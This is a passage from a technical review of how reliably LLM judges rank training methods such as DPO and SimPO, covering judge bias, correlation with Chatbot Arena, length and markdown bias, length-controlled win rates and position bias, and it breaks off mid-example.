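GPT-4 also agreed with people more often on that comparison when given the simple prompt, 70% of the time against 67% with the concise prompt. If all the figures in the DPO column cover the same pairs of summaries, then to lower DPO's win rate from 58% to 47%, GPT-4 with the simple prompt must have chosen PPO where people chose DPO on about 20.5% of pairs, and the reverse on 9.5%. With the concise prompt, the split would be 18.5% to 14.5%. GPT-4 therefore disagreed with people more often with the concise prompt, but its win rate was closer to theirs because more of the disagreements cancelled out.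 The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones, which they could know only because they had collected human votes.

### Bias survives averaging

Mistakes that fall on both methods equally are noise, and mistakes that favour one of them are bias. Let w be the share of pairs in which people prefer method A to method B. If a judge reverses a share e of its verdicts at random, and a bias then moves a further share b of all pairs from A to B, the win rate it will report for A, given enough prompts, is

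0.5 + (1 − 2e)(w − 0.5) − b.

Noise shrinks A's lead but can't reverse it if e is below one half, but bias reverses it if b is greater than the lead that remains after noise.

Suppose people prefer method A's response to method B's in 52% of pairs. A noisy judge that gets 20% of verdicts wrong at random would pick A in 51.2% of pairs, so it would still rank the methods as people do. A biased judge whose only errors are to switch 4% of all verdicts from A to B would pick A in 48% and reverse the ranking, even though it agrees with people on 96% of pairs, compared with 80% for the noisy judge.

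| Prompts | Chance that the noisy judge favours A (right) | Chance that the biased judge favours B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 66% |
| 805 | 75% | 87% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 99.8% |

Using more prompts reduces the effect of a judge's noise but not of its bias. With 5,000 prompts, the biased judge's result of 48% would be statistically significant, and a paper could report with a narrow confidence interval that B, the worse method, is better.

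A bias of 4 points is not extreme. The win rate GPT-4 gave DPO was 4 points from the human one with the better of its two prompts and 11 points away with the other. If people preferred A by 60 to 40, a 4-point bias would not change the winner, because A would still win with 56%. When both methods are compared with a common baseline, as on AlpacaEval 2, the bias can change their ranking only if it differs between the two methods.

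*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) observes that confidence intervals usually include only the uncertainty from sampling, because common practice treats judges as perfectly accurate. It also examines when a ranking can be recovered from an imperfect judge. If the judge behaves in a constant way, two-level scores are enough to identify the ranking, but with three or more levels constant behavior is not sufficient.

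### What a high correlation with Chatbot Arena proves

Length-controlled AlpacaEval reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ranking. Method papers rely heavily on such figures. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlpacaEval is the only automatic evaluator used in more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation.

However, leaderboards include many pairs of very unequal models, which are easy to rank. Xu and colleagues point out that developers mostly compare models with the same base and different training recipes. They therefore recalculated the correlations using only pairs of models with similar benchmark scores.

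They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If two rankings order C pairs of models the same way and D pairs differently, with no ties, then τ = (C − D) / (C + D). The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, so a τ of 0 means the benchmark does no better than chance.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
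| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval orders about 93% of all model pairs as Arena voters do, but only about 60% of pairs whose scores are within 2 points of each other. Recent papers report an average improvement of 2 points, according to Xu and colleagues. AlphaPO led SimPO by about that much on the length-controlled measure. It led DPO by more than 5 points in every comparison, and the benchmark is much more dependable for gaps of that size.

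Some of this decline is unavoidable. Xu and colleagues chose pairs of models by the benchmark's own scores, and when two scores are 1 point apart, chance could have put them in either order. Human voters may also barely distinguish some of these models. So bias may not explain the whole drop, but a reader of a method paper faces the same uncertainty whatever the cause.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided the second problem in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They selected pairs of models by the difference in Arena rating and dropped any pair whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so people had clearly distinguished the models in each remaining pair. Almost every judge still got sharply worse as the differences shrank. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval prompts, τ fell by 0.25 for models about 40 rating points apart, which means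 that one more pair in eight was ranked in the wrong order. At that difference in rating, the stronger model should win about 56% of votes.

Using a fixed baseline may add errors beyond those of the judge. AlpacaEval ranks models only by their results against one opponent. Xu and colleagues did the same for ten Arena models, but with human votes instead of a language model judge. The correlation with the official Arena ranking stayed below 0.6 whichever opponent they chose. Each ranking used only a fraction of the votes, so noise must explain part of the mismatch. But an opponent that is far too strong or too weak also gives every model nearly the same win rate, which makes the models hard to rank.

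Even across whole leaderboards, scores from LLM judges now correlate less well with rankings based on human votes. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared benchmark scores for 23 models with Arena rankings from April 2025. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.91 for Arena-Hard. Every benchmark they tested correlated less well than at its release, which they attribute to the stronger models in their sample. The comparison with the original figures isn't exact, because they also used Arena rankings that correct for style.

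Individual errors can be large. Google's Gemma 2 9B ranked 74th on the Arena and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 22nd, yet Gemma had the higher length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, 44.9% to 39.2%. Someone comparing two training methods would normally take a lead of nearly 6 points seriously.

IFEval, a benchmark that uses no judge, provides the best evidence that these correlations prove little about judging. It tests whether a model obeys specific instructions, such as formatting rules, that a program can check. In the study by Liu and colleagues, its correlation with the Arena was 0.92, slightly higher than Arena-Hard's, even though IFEval doesn't measure which answer people would prefer. Its correlation is high because models that follow instructions precisely also tend to be good at other tasks. A judge's high correlation could come from the same general differences in ability, which are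 much smaller between two models fine-tuned from the same base.

Comparing models with a common base might also make judging easier. The models share most of their knowledge and writing habits, so a judge's bias toward those habits would cancel out, leaving only the differences that the two training methods introduced. But if one method made answers longer or more confident and the judge favors such answers, that bias would still distort the comparison.

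### The choice of judge

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) measured how well 48 judges could rank 63 models. Forty of the judges each paired one of ten language models with one of four ways of asking for a verdict, and the other eight were reward models. Every judge scored the models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, producing 1.5 million scores in total. The researchers then compared the resulting rankings with human votes on difficult English prompts from the Arena.

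The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B choosing from five labels between "Very Bad" and "Very Good", reached a τ of 0.83, which means it put about one pair in twelve in the wrong order. Some reward models with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well. How the judge was asked for a verdict mattered nearly as much as which language model was used. Direct comparison with a baseline answer, the format most method papers use, did worse than asking for a score, except with GPT-4o.

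Gera and colleagues also measured judges' bias for and against particular models. They first corrected for what they call decisiveness, a judge's tendency to exaggerate the gaps between models. For example, where people prefer the stronger model in 80% of pairs, Llama 3.1 405B tends to prefer it in more than 90%. This doesn't change the order of the models, and it can even help, since larger gaps can be detected with fewer prompts. After the correction, they took the difference between a model's win rate according to the judge and according to people, and averaged it over all the model's opponents.

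Bias for or against individual models changes the ranking. Most judges overrated a model called Athene-70B, and many put it first. People ranked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges' ranking accuracy correlated negatively with this kind of bias (−0.56) and positively with decisiveness (0.55). Many judges shared the same favourites, so when a researcher checks one judge against another, the two may agree on the same error. Gera and colleagues warn that choices about the judge are quite likely to reverse a paper's conclusion.

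Gao and colleagues tested twelve judges on 18 models and found similar sensitivity. With AlpacaEval prompts and simple win-or-lose verdicts, the Spearman correlation with the Arena was 0.91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.53 for Mixtral 8x7B and −0.13 for Llama 2 7B. All four did better with Arena-Hard prompts. Arena-Hard's five-point scale mostly made rankings worse. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced GPT-4o's correlation from 0.88 to 0.66 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.90 to 0.50.

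They also asked whether accuracy on single answers identifies the judges that rank well. To keep everything else equal, they used the same human votes from AlpacaFarm to score both the judges' individual verdicts and the rankings those verdicts produced. The two scores put the judges in substantially different orders. Thakur and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, had reported a more hopeful result. Judges with much lower agreement, and even a crude word-matching method, ranked models about as well as the best judges did, though on questions where people largely agree about the right answer.

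Judges match people's rankings less well on tasks that depend on taste. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers creative work for marketing, compared judges' rankings with those of human panels. Spearman correlations were typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often changed the models' order. The paper concludes that judges should not select or rank models for such work.

### Do mistakes on close pairs matter?

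*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) gives a good argument that critics make too much of judges' inconsistency. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which reversing a verdict between two competitors whose scores differ by Δ changes the log-likelihood of the data by |Δ|. Δ is 0.08 when the true preference is 52% and 2 when it is 88%, so a reversed verdict on the second pair provides 25 times as much evidence of an error. Agreement rates count both mistakes equally and give most of their weight to pairs that hardly affect the ranking.

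One test used simulated judges that all matched human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that spread their mistakes evenly across pairs recovered the human ranking much better than judges that erred mainly on pairs far apart in quality.

Six real judges gave similar results on two collections of 200 texts each, school reading passages and student essays. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On the reading passages, Google's small Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict only 22% of the time when the order was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings correlated about equally with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across judges and collections, consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking quality well (0.90), while consistency on close pairs hardly predicted it (0.25).

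This explains how an unreliable judge can produce a respectable leaderboard. It doesn't help someone comparing two similar methods, because there are no distant competitors to keep the ranking accurate. Brocai and Becker concede that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when people rank leading models of similar strength. They also say that a judge that handles distant pairs well but decides close ones by length is much better than one that does the reverse. That is true for ranking 200 texts, but the first judge could be the worse one for choosing between DPO and SimPO.

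The argument does not transfer perfectly to training methods, since Brocai and Becker ranked individual texts. Models trained with two methods, A and B, can have the same average quality but give very different answers to a given prompt, with A's much better on one prompt and B's much better on the next. A judge may get each of those prompts right, but a small bias on prompts where the better answer is unclear can still change which method ranks higher.

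### Five judges and nine models in 2026

Han and Kim preregistered and tested the hypothesis that judges would agree poorly with people on single verdicts (median kappa below 0.6) but well on rankings (median τ above 0.8). Unlike the comparisons with Arena leaderboards, their study used the same prompts and answers for the judges' rankings and the people's.

The researchers took 4,000 Arena battles from 2025 between nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The battles covered 33 pairings, and the researchers left out votes for a tie. Each judge saw every battle in both orders, and if it preferred the other response when the order changed, they counted the result as a tie. They then used a Bradley-Terry model to produce one ranking from the human votes and one from each judge's verdicts.

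| Judge | Kendall's τ with the human ranking | Pairs in a different order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

The median of 0.67 missed the threshold, so the data did not support the hypothesis. Leaving out Luna raises the median only to 0.78. However, a ranking of only nine models is coarse, and each judge's τ was within the range that random mistakes alone could have produced. The judges' systematic preferences for certain providers' models are better evidence that some mistakes were not random.

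The two larger Claude models did worse than the smaller, cheaper Haiku. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may care more about correctness and less about presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. If so, upgrading to a stronger judge could give a researcher better verdicts but a ranking further from what users prefer.

Researchers without human labels often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. To test whether this helps, Han and Kim used three cheap judges, one from each provider, on the 23 pairings where human labels showed a statistically significant winner. They counted how often a judge found a significant winner and how often that winner matched the humans' choice.

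| Judges | Pairings with a conclusion, out of 23 | Conclusions that match the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 90% of the replicated conclusions were right, compared with 80% of those from a single judge. The whole improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes, which left 15 of the 23 pairings without a conclusion. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other did not improve accuracy, and both got the same pairing wrong. A researcher who had only the verdicts could not tell whether replication had filtered out mistakes or made no difference. Pooling all five judges did no better than using the best single judge.

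Han and Kim also drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles to see how many verdicts each judge, or how many human votes, it took to pick the human winner at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of 23 pairings, while human votes needed at least 50 on eight of them. A judge that shares the voters' preferences is less noisy than single voters, so it can need fewer verdicts. But Sonnet did not reliably pick the human winner at any sample size on 6 pairings, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. In many of these cases, the judge's overall win rate favored the method that lost the human vote, so more verdicts would not have helped.

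Luna's result needs particular caution because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned at low effort. Luna's poor ranking may be due to that setting rather than the model, and the benefit of replication depended entirely on Luna. They had also planned a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing part of the results, citing logistical reasons.

Even this study had too few votes to settle the close comparisons that most method papers make. Each pairing had about 120 human votes, so a model had to win roughly 59% of them for its lead to be statistically significant. Confirming a 52% win rate with human judges would take about 2,400 votes, twenty times as many. At AlpacaEval's listed price for crowd workers, that would cost around $720 per pair of methods.

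## How far does answer length sway the result?

Length bias often helps one training method more than another, because methods differ in how much they lengthen a model's answers. If the judge favors long answers, the method that lengthens them more gets extra wins, which look like evidence of better training in a results table.

### Training methods change answer length

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, with DPO on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of only 5%. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from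 its starting point, led to even longer answers.

The DPO loss is part of the reason. The log-ratio for an answer sums one term per token, so a long answer can build up a larger total than a short one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO is sensitive to length in this way, and a modified loss that cut answer length by 10% to 40% while improving performance. Park and colleagues instead add α|y_w| − α|y_l| inside the σ of the DPO loss. Pairs with a longer winner then start with a lower loss and change the model less, while pairs with a shorter winner change it more.

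Reward models can also introduce a preference for long answers when they choose the training pairs, before DPO or SimPO starts. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had ten reward models score GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same prompts. All ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest. PairRM and ArmoRM, which chose the training pairs in the AlphaPO comparison, were not among the ten, but a reward model with this preference would select long answers as the preferred ones in the training data.

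Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's division by answer length shortened answers by up to 25% compared with the same loss without it, and raised win rates. The same division also works on DPO, a variant that Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) call LN-DPO. Their paper, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compares it with DPO and SimPO on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, searching a wide range of settings for each method. The best models averaged 119.8 tokens per answer with DPO, about 101 with LN-DPO and about 92 with SimPO. A reward model scored their answers above the SFT model's on 60.7%, 62.0% and 63.7% of prompts respectively, so the shorter answers were no worse by that measure. The researchers cut off all answers at 256 tokens, which may hide some of DPO's extra length.

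However, models trained with SimPO do not always write shorter answers than those trained with DPO. On Arena-Hard, Meng and colleagues' SimPO models wrote about 5% more. A length bias could therefore help either method, depending on the experiment, and readers can only tell which if the paper reports answer lengths.

### What one sentence in the prompt can do

Without training any models, Dubois and colleagues measured how much verbosity affects scores on AlpacaEval 2. They asked existing models to answer either with as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers against its own ordinary ones.

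| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: length-controlled | No request: raw | No request: length-controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

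Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detailed answers raised its raw win rate by 14 points, about seven times the average improvement that Xu and colleagues report for recent method papers. So a training method that only taught a model to give more detail could look like a large advance.

### The length-controlled win rate

The length-controlled columns come from a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt from three things: the model, the difference in length and the prompt. With the baseline's own constants folded in, the formula is

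P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ_x ).

- θ is the model's general strength against the baseline.
- Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of Δ over the prompts. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so that extra length counts for less and less.
- φ is how strongly the verdicts on this model follow length.
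- γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly this model's results depend on it.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ_x for every prompt from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit θ, φ and ψ separately to the verdicts on each model, so a new entry does not change the old scores. To remove the length term, they set Δ to zero, then predict the win probability on every prompt and average the predictions. A model identical to the baseline still scores 50.

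An invented example shows how the correction can reverse a result. Method A's answers are 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's on half the prompts and equally long on the rest. Method B's answers are 500 characters longer on half the prompts and 500 shorter on the other half. In both cases s is 500, so Δ/s is 2 or 0 for A, and 1 or −1 for B. Suppose φ is 1.2 for both methods, θ is −0.4 for A and −0.2 for B, and the prompt term is zero.

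| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability where its answers are longer | σ(−0.4 + 1.2 × 0.96) = 68% | σ(−0.2 + 1.2 × 0.76) = 67% |
| Win probability on the other prompts | σ(−0.4) = 40% | σ(−0.2 − 1.2 × 0.76) = 25% |
| Raw win rate | 54% | 46% |
| Length-controlled win rate | σ(−0.4) = 40% | σ(−0.2) = 45% |

A leads by 8 points on the raw win rate and trails by 5 on the length-controlled one.

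Changes of this size occurred on the real leaderboard. A Mistral model that was trained with DPO and picked the best of 16 answers to each prompt averaged 2,616 characters per answer and had a raw win rate of 34.9%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and had a raw win rate of 15.8%. After the correction, their win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%, respectively. Openly available models trained on preferences fell the most places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the models' developers having exploited the length bias.

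The length correction raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This increase is the main evidence for the correction, but it is weaker than it looks because a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07. It is also little evidence of how well the correction ranks similar models, which the raw win rate ordered slightly better in Xu and colleagues' figures.

The length correction does not remove the whole effect of verbosity. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its length-controlled win rate by 5 points, and asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise lowered its rate by 8. Both shifts are larger than AlphaPO's length-controlled lead over SimPO, which was 3.3 points in the setups with PairRM data.

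Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But in their own Mistral result the length-controlled rate is lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%. The comparison is also a poor test, because the length-controlled rate is usually higher when a model's answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and that doesn't show whether one training method lengthened them more than another. DPO's length-controlled rate is also higher than its raw one in three of the four setups in the AlphaPO paper.

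### Where the correction goes wrong

The regression has no information about what the extra words contain. Suppose a method teaches a model to include a safety warning that its shorter answers used to omit. If the judge rewards the longer answers, the regression attributes those wins to length through φ, and the length-controlled rate gives the method too little credit. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that this approach assumes one wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. But an answer shortened to the baseline's length might lose the warning, and users of the model would not get that shortened answer.

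A different problem arises when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's. The regression then has few or no prompts for estimating how the model does at equal length, so it has to extrapolate. AlpacaEval does not check for this. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the concern about one of its own models, whose answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters. GPT-4 Turbo's entire answers average 2,049 characters.

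Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that the concern is realistic. They told GPT-4 Turbo to write answers of a set length and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers of 600 to 800 words had a raw win rate of 71.2% and a length-controlled win rate of 54.3%. For answers of 800 to 1,000 words, the raw rate was only 4 points lower, at 67.0%, but the length-controlled rate was 18 points lower, at 36.2%. The longest answers may well have been somewhat worse, but the small drop in the raw rate gives little reason to think they were much worse.

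Very short answers can also distort the length-corrected win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones of about the baseline's length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of length and gave 25.9%. The released version penalises large values of the length coefficient φ and gives 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

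The published score controls for length but not for formatting. A method that teaches a model to use headings, bullet points and bold type therefore keeps any wins it gets that way, except where the formatting also adds length. Dubois and colleagues note that one could add formatting features to the regression.

### Information mass and length-matched baselines

Hu and colleagues argue that judges do not reward length itself. They assume that the quality of an answer is proportional to the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

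Their experiments support this. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which added length but no information, its win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Long answers full of loosely related material also lost. When they asked for thorough coverage of all relevant aspects, the win rate went up. So GPT-4 Turbo, which both wrote and judged these answers, does not automatically prefer padded text.

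The split itself is less well supported. Hu and colleagues varied each part by changing the prompt, and asking for more detail may also make an answer more correct. Entropy is a poor measure of useful information, because irrelevant facts raise it too. Still, the split explains why correcting for length alone can penalise the wrong thing.

Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, changes the comparison instead of correcting the score afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo writes five baseline answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word interval from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compares the tested model's answer with the baseline answer from the same interval. Hu and colleagues used this method to check how much of DPO's gain came from length, comparing three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO.

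| Tülu 2 | Average words, before and after DPO | Gain in raw AlpacaEval win rate | Gain on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

DPO made the answers about 40% longer, and between 68% and 84% of its gain remained against the matched baselines. DPO therefore improved these models as rated by the judge, but the longer answers made the improvement look larger than it was.

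The surviving share may be too low, because the length intervals are wide. An answer of 199 words is compared with baselines that average 146 words and win only 21% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, while an answer of 201 words is compared with baselines that average 355 words and win 47%. DPO raised Tülu's average length from near this boundary to well above it, so many answers were probably compared with much stronger baselines after training than before.

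### Has length bias disappeared?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much length affects a judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. This correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, and they recommend that researchers stop treating verbosity as a leading concern with standard pairwise prompts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found strong length effects in some judges and even stronger effects of formatting.

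Soumik used artificial pairs of answers on which an unbiased judge should declare a tie. In 50 length pairs, one answer elaborated on the other without adding facts. The longer answers averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. In 50 style pairs, the same content appeared once as plain prose and once in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or marked-up answer minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. All five of Soumik's judges are also among Norman and colleagues' 21, so the two studies can be compared directly.

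| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Length bias (Soumik) | Markdown bias (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

So newer judges can't explain the difference between the two papers' results. The papers measured different things. MT-Bench pairs are natural answers from models of very different quality, so one answer is usually clearly better, and a judge that picks it will show little sign of a length bias. The answers in each of Soumik's pairs differ almost only in length, so any preference for length shows fully. Two similar training methods will produce many pairs of nearly equal quality, and Soumik's measure is more informative for those pairs.

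Dilution by easy pairs does not seem enough to explain the reported correlation, however. If Llama's preference for longer answers affected only pairs of equal quality, and these made up a quarter of MT-Bench (about the share that people labelled as ties), the preference would still produce a correlation of roughly 0.09, some 80 times the reported value. In the remaining pairs, longer answers may have been slightly worse, for instance because weak models rambled, which could have offset the bias. A correlation on natural answers cannot separate the length bias from such a difference in quality.

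The reported correlations are also oddly close together. With 2,391 pairs, each has a standard error of about 0.02. The judges agree on most pairs, so their errors are partly shared, but one would still expect the correlations to vary by roughly 0.01. Instead, 17 of the 21 fall between 0 and 0.005. Some step in the calculation, perhaps the way it combines the two answer orders, may be cancelling part of the effect of length. Until someone recomputes the correlations from the individual verdicts, they are weak evidence that length no longer matters.

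The judges' instructions may also explain some of the difference. Norman and colleagues used one prompt and suppressed or limited reasoning. Soumik's baseline was a minimal prompt. When the judges had to reason step by step, GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. With both reasoning and a five-part rubric that included completeness, the scores were +0.28 and +0.14. Norman and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for other rubrics, and nobody has run the two papers' prompts on the same pairs.

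Soumik's bias scores are also imprecise. With 50 pairs, a score can have a standard error of up to 0.14, so the data do not establish that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers short answers or that it differs from GPT-4o. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro prefer long answers too strongly for chance to explain. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from the same family as Pro, wrote the extra text, and the judges might favor other kinds of padding less. In 25 further pairs, one answer was a complete text and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they do reward length when it adds content.

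The markdown bias is large in four of the five judges, and it depends on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference in creative writing. Step-by-step reasoning reduced its overall bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Two methods that produce equally long answers could therefore differ in win rate because one produces more bullet points. Soumik ran these tests in spring 2025, and later judges may behave differently.

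### Do people want longer answers too?

If people also like longer answers, a judge that prefers them is predicting human choices correctly, and correcting for length makes its scores less accurate. Hu and colleagues have the best evidence for this objection. They asked 25 people who work in technology or research to compare GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when prompted to be concise or detailed. A third prompt asked for answers that were detailed but also relevant and logical.

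| Answers requested | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge | Length-controlled win rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The judge's raw win rates were within about 5 points of the human ones, while the length-controlled rates were off by 7 to 24 points. People voted on answers of unequal length, whereas the length correction estimates what would happen at equal length, so Hu and colleagues are not quite fair in regarding this gap as a serious fault of the length-controlled rate. But the table does show that these people liked detail about as much as the judge did. When the people and the judge compared answers with AdapAlpaca's length-matched baselines, the judge's win rates were within about 1 point of the human ones.

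Length also sways people who vote on Chatbot Arena. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group then running the site, added length and markdown to the statistical model behind the leaderboard and found that the ranking changed. AlpacaEval's designers originally didn't correct for length because people in their data had similar biases. They changed their minds when developers began to gain from length in ways the designers thought human raters would probably not have allowed.

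Judges can also share a human preference but hold it too strongly, as GPT-4 did with long summaries in the DPO paper. Soumik, the study's author, and one volunteer compared 30 of the style pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53%. Two raters are very few, and the margin of error is about 13 points. But even if people's true rate were 70%, the top of that range, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% would be much too high, while Llama's 73% would be about right.

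Whether to correct for length depends on what the comparison is for. A raw win rate from a judge with human-like tastes is the better measure for predicting which of two models people would choose, and correcting it can make the prediction worse. But a higher raw win rate isn't enough to show that one training method is better than another, because anyone can make a model's answers more detailed by adding a sentence to its prompt, as Dubois and colleagues did. A method whose advantage comes from longer answers also has to beat a model prompted that way.

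## Do answer order and test settings change the winner?

Many judges that compare two answers tend to favour either the first or the second, whatever its quality. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found this position bias to be strong in all three judges they tested. Most favoured the first answer, and Claude v1 also favoured whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A".

Researchers measure position bias in two ways, both of which require judging each pair of answers once in each order. The first-place share is the share of verdicts that favor the answer shown first. It should be 50%, since each answer is shown first once. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes with the order. A judge that picked at random would flip on half the pairs but still have a first-place share of 50%.

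Norman and colleagues define their bias score as how far the first-place share is from one half. On MT-Bench, the score ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They also repeated the comparisons several times for most judges. In the table, a repeat reliability of 1 means the judge gave the same verdict every time.

| Judge | Bias score, MT-Bench | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
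|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the highest repeat reliability and also the strongest position bias. These are compatible, since a judge that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. A paper that reports only repeat reliability therefore gives no evidence that order doesn't matter. MiniMax flips almost as often as Qwen but hardly favours either position, so most of its flips are probably noise.

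The bias scores seem to be about twice what their definition allows. When a judge picks the same winner in both orders, it chooses the first position once and the second position once, so only flipped pairs can move the first-position share away from 50%. A judge's score therefore can't exceed half its flip rate. Qwen's flip rate is 18.9%, so its score could be at most about 0.095. Of the 17 judges with both a bias score and a flip rate, nine exceed their limit, but none exceeds its full flip rate by more than 0.006. The scores are probably the difference between the two positions' shares, in which case Qwen favours one position by about 60 to 40.

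### What judging both orders can and cannot fix

Suppose methods A and B answer 200 prompts. The judge clearly prefers A's answer on 66 of them and B's on 54. On the other 80, the answers are so close that it picks whichever comes first. If it judges both orders and contradictory verdicts count as ties, the results are:

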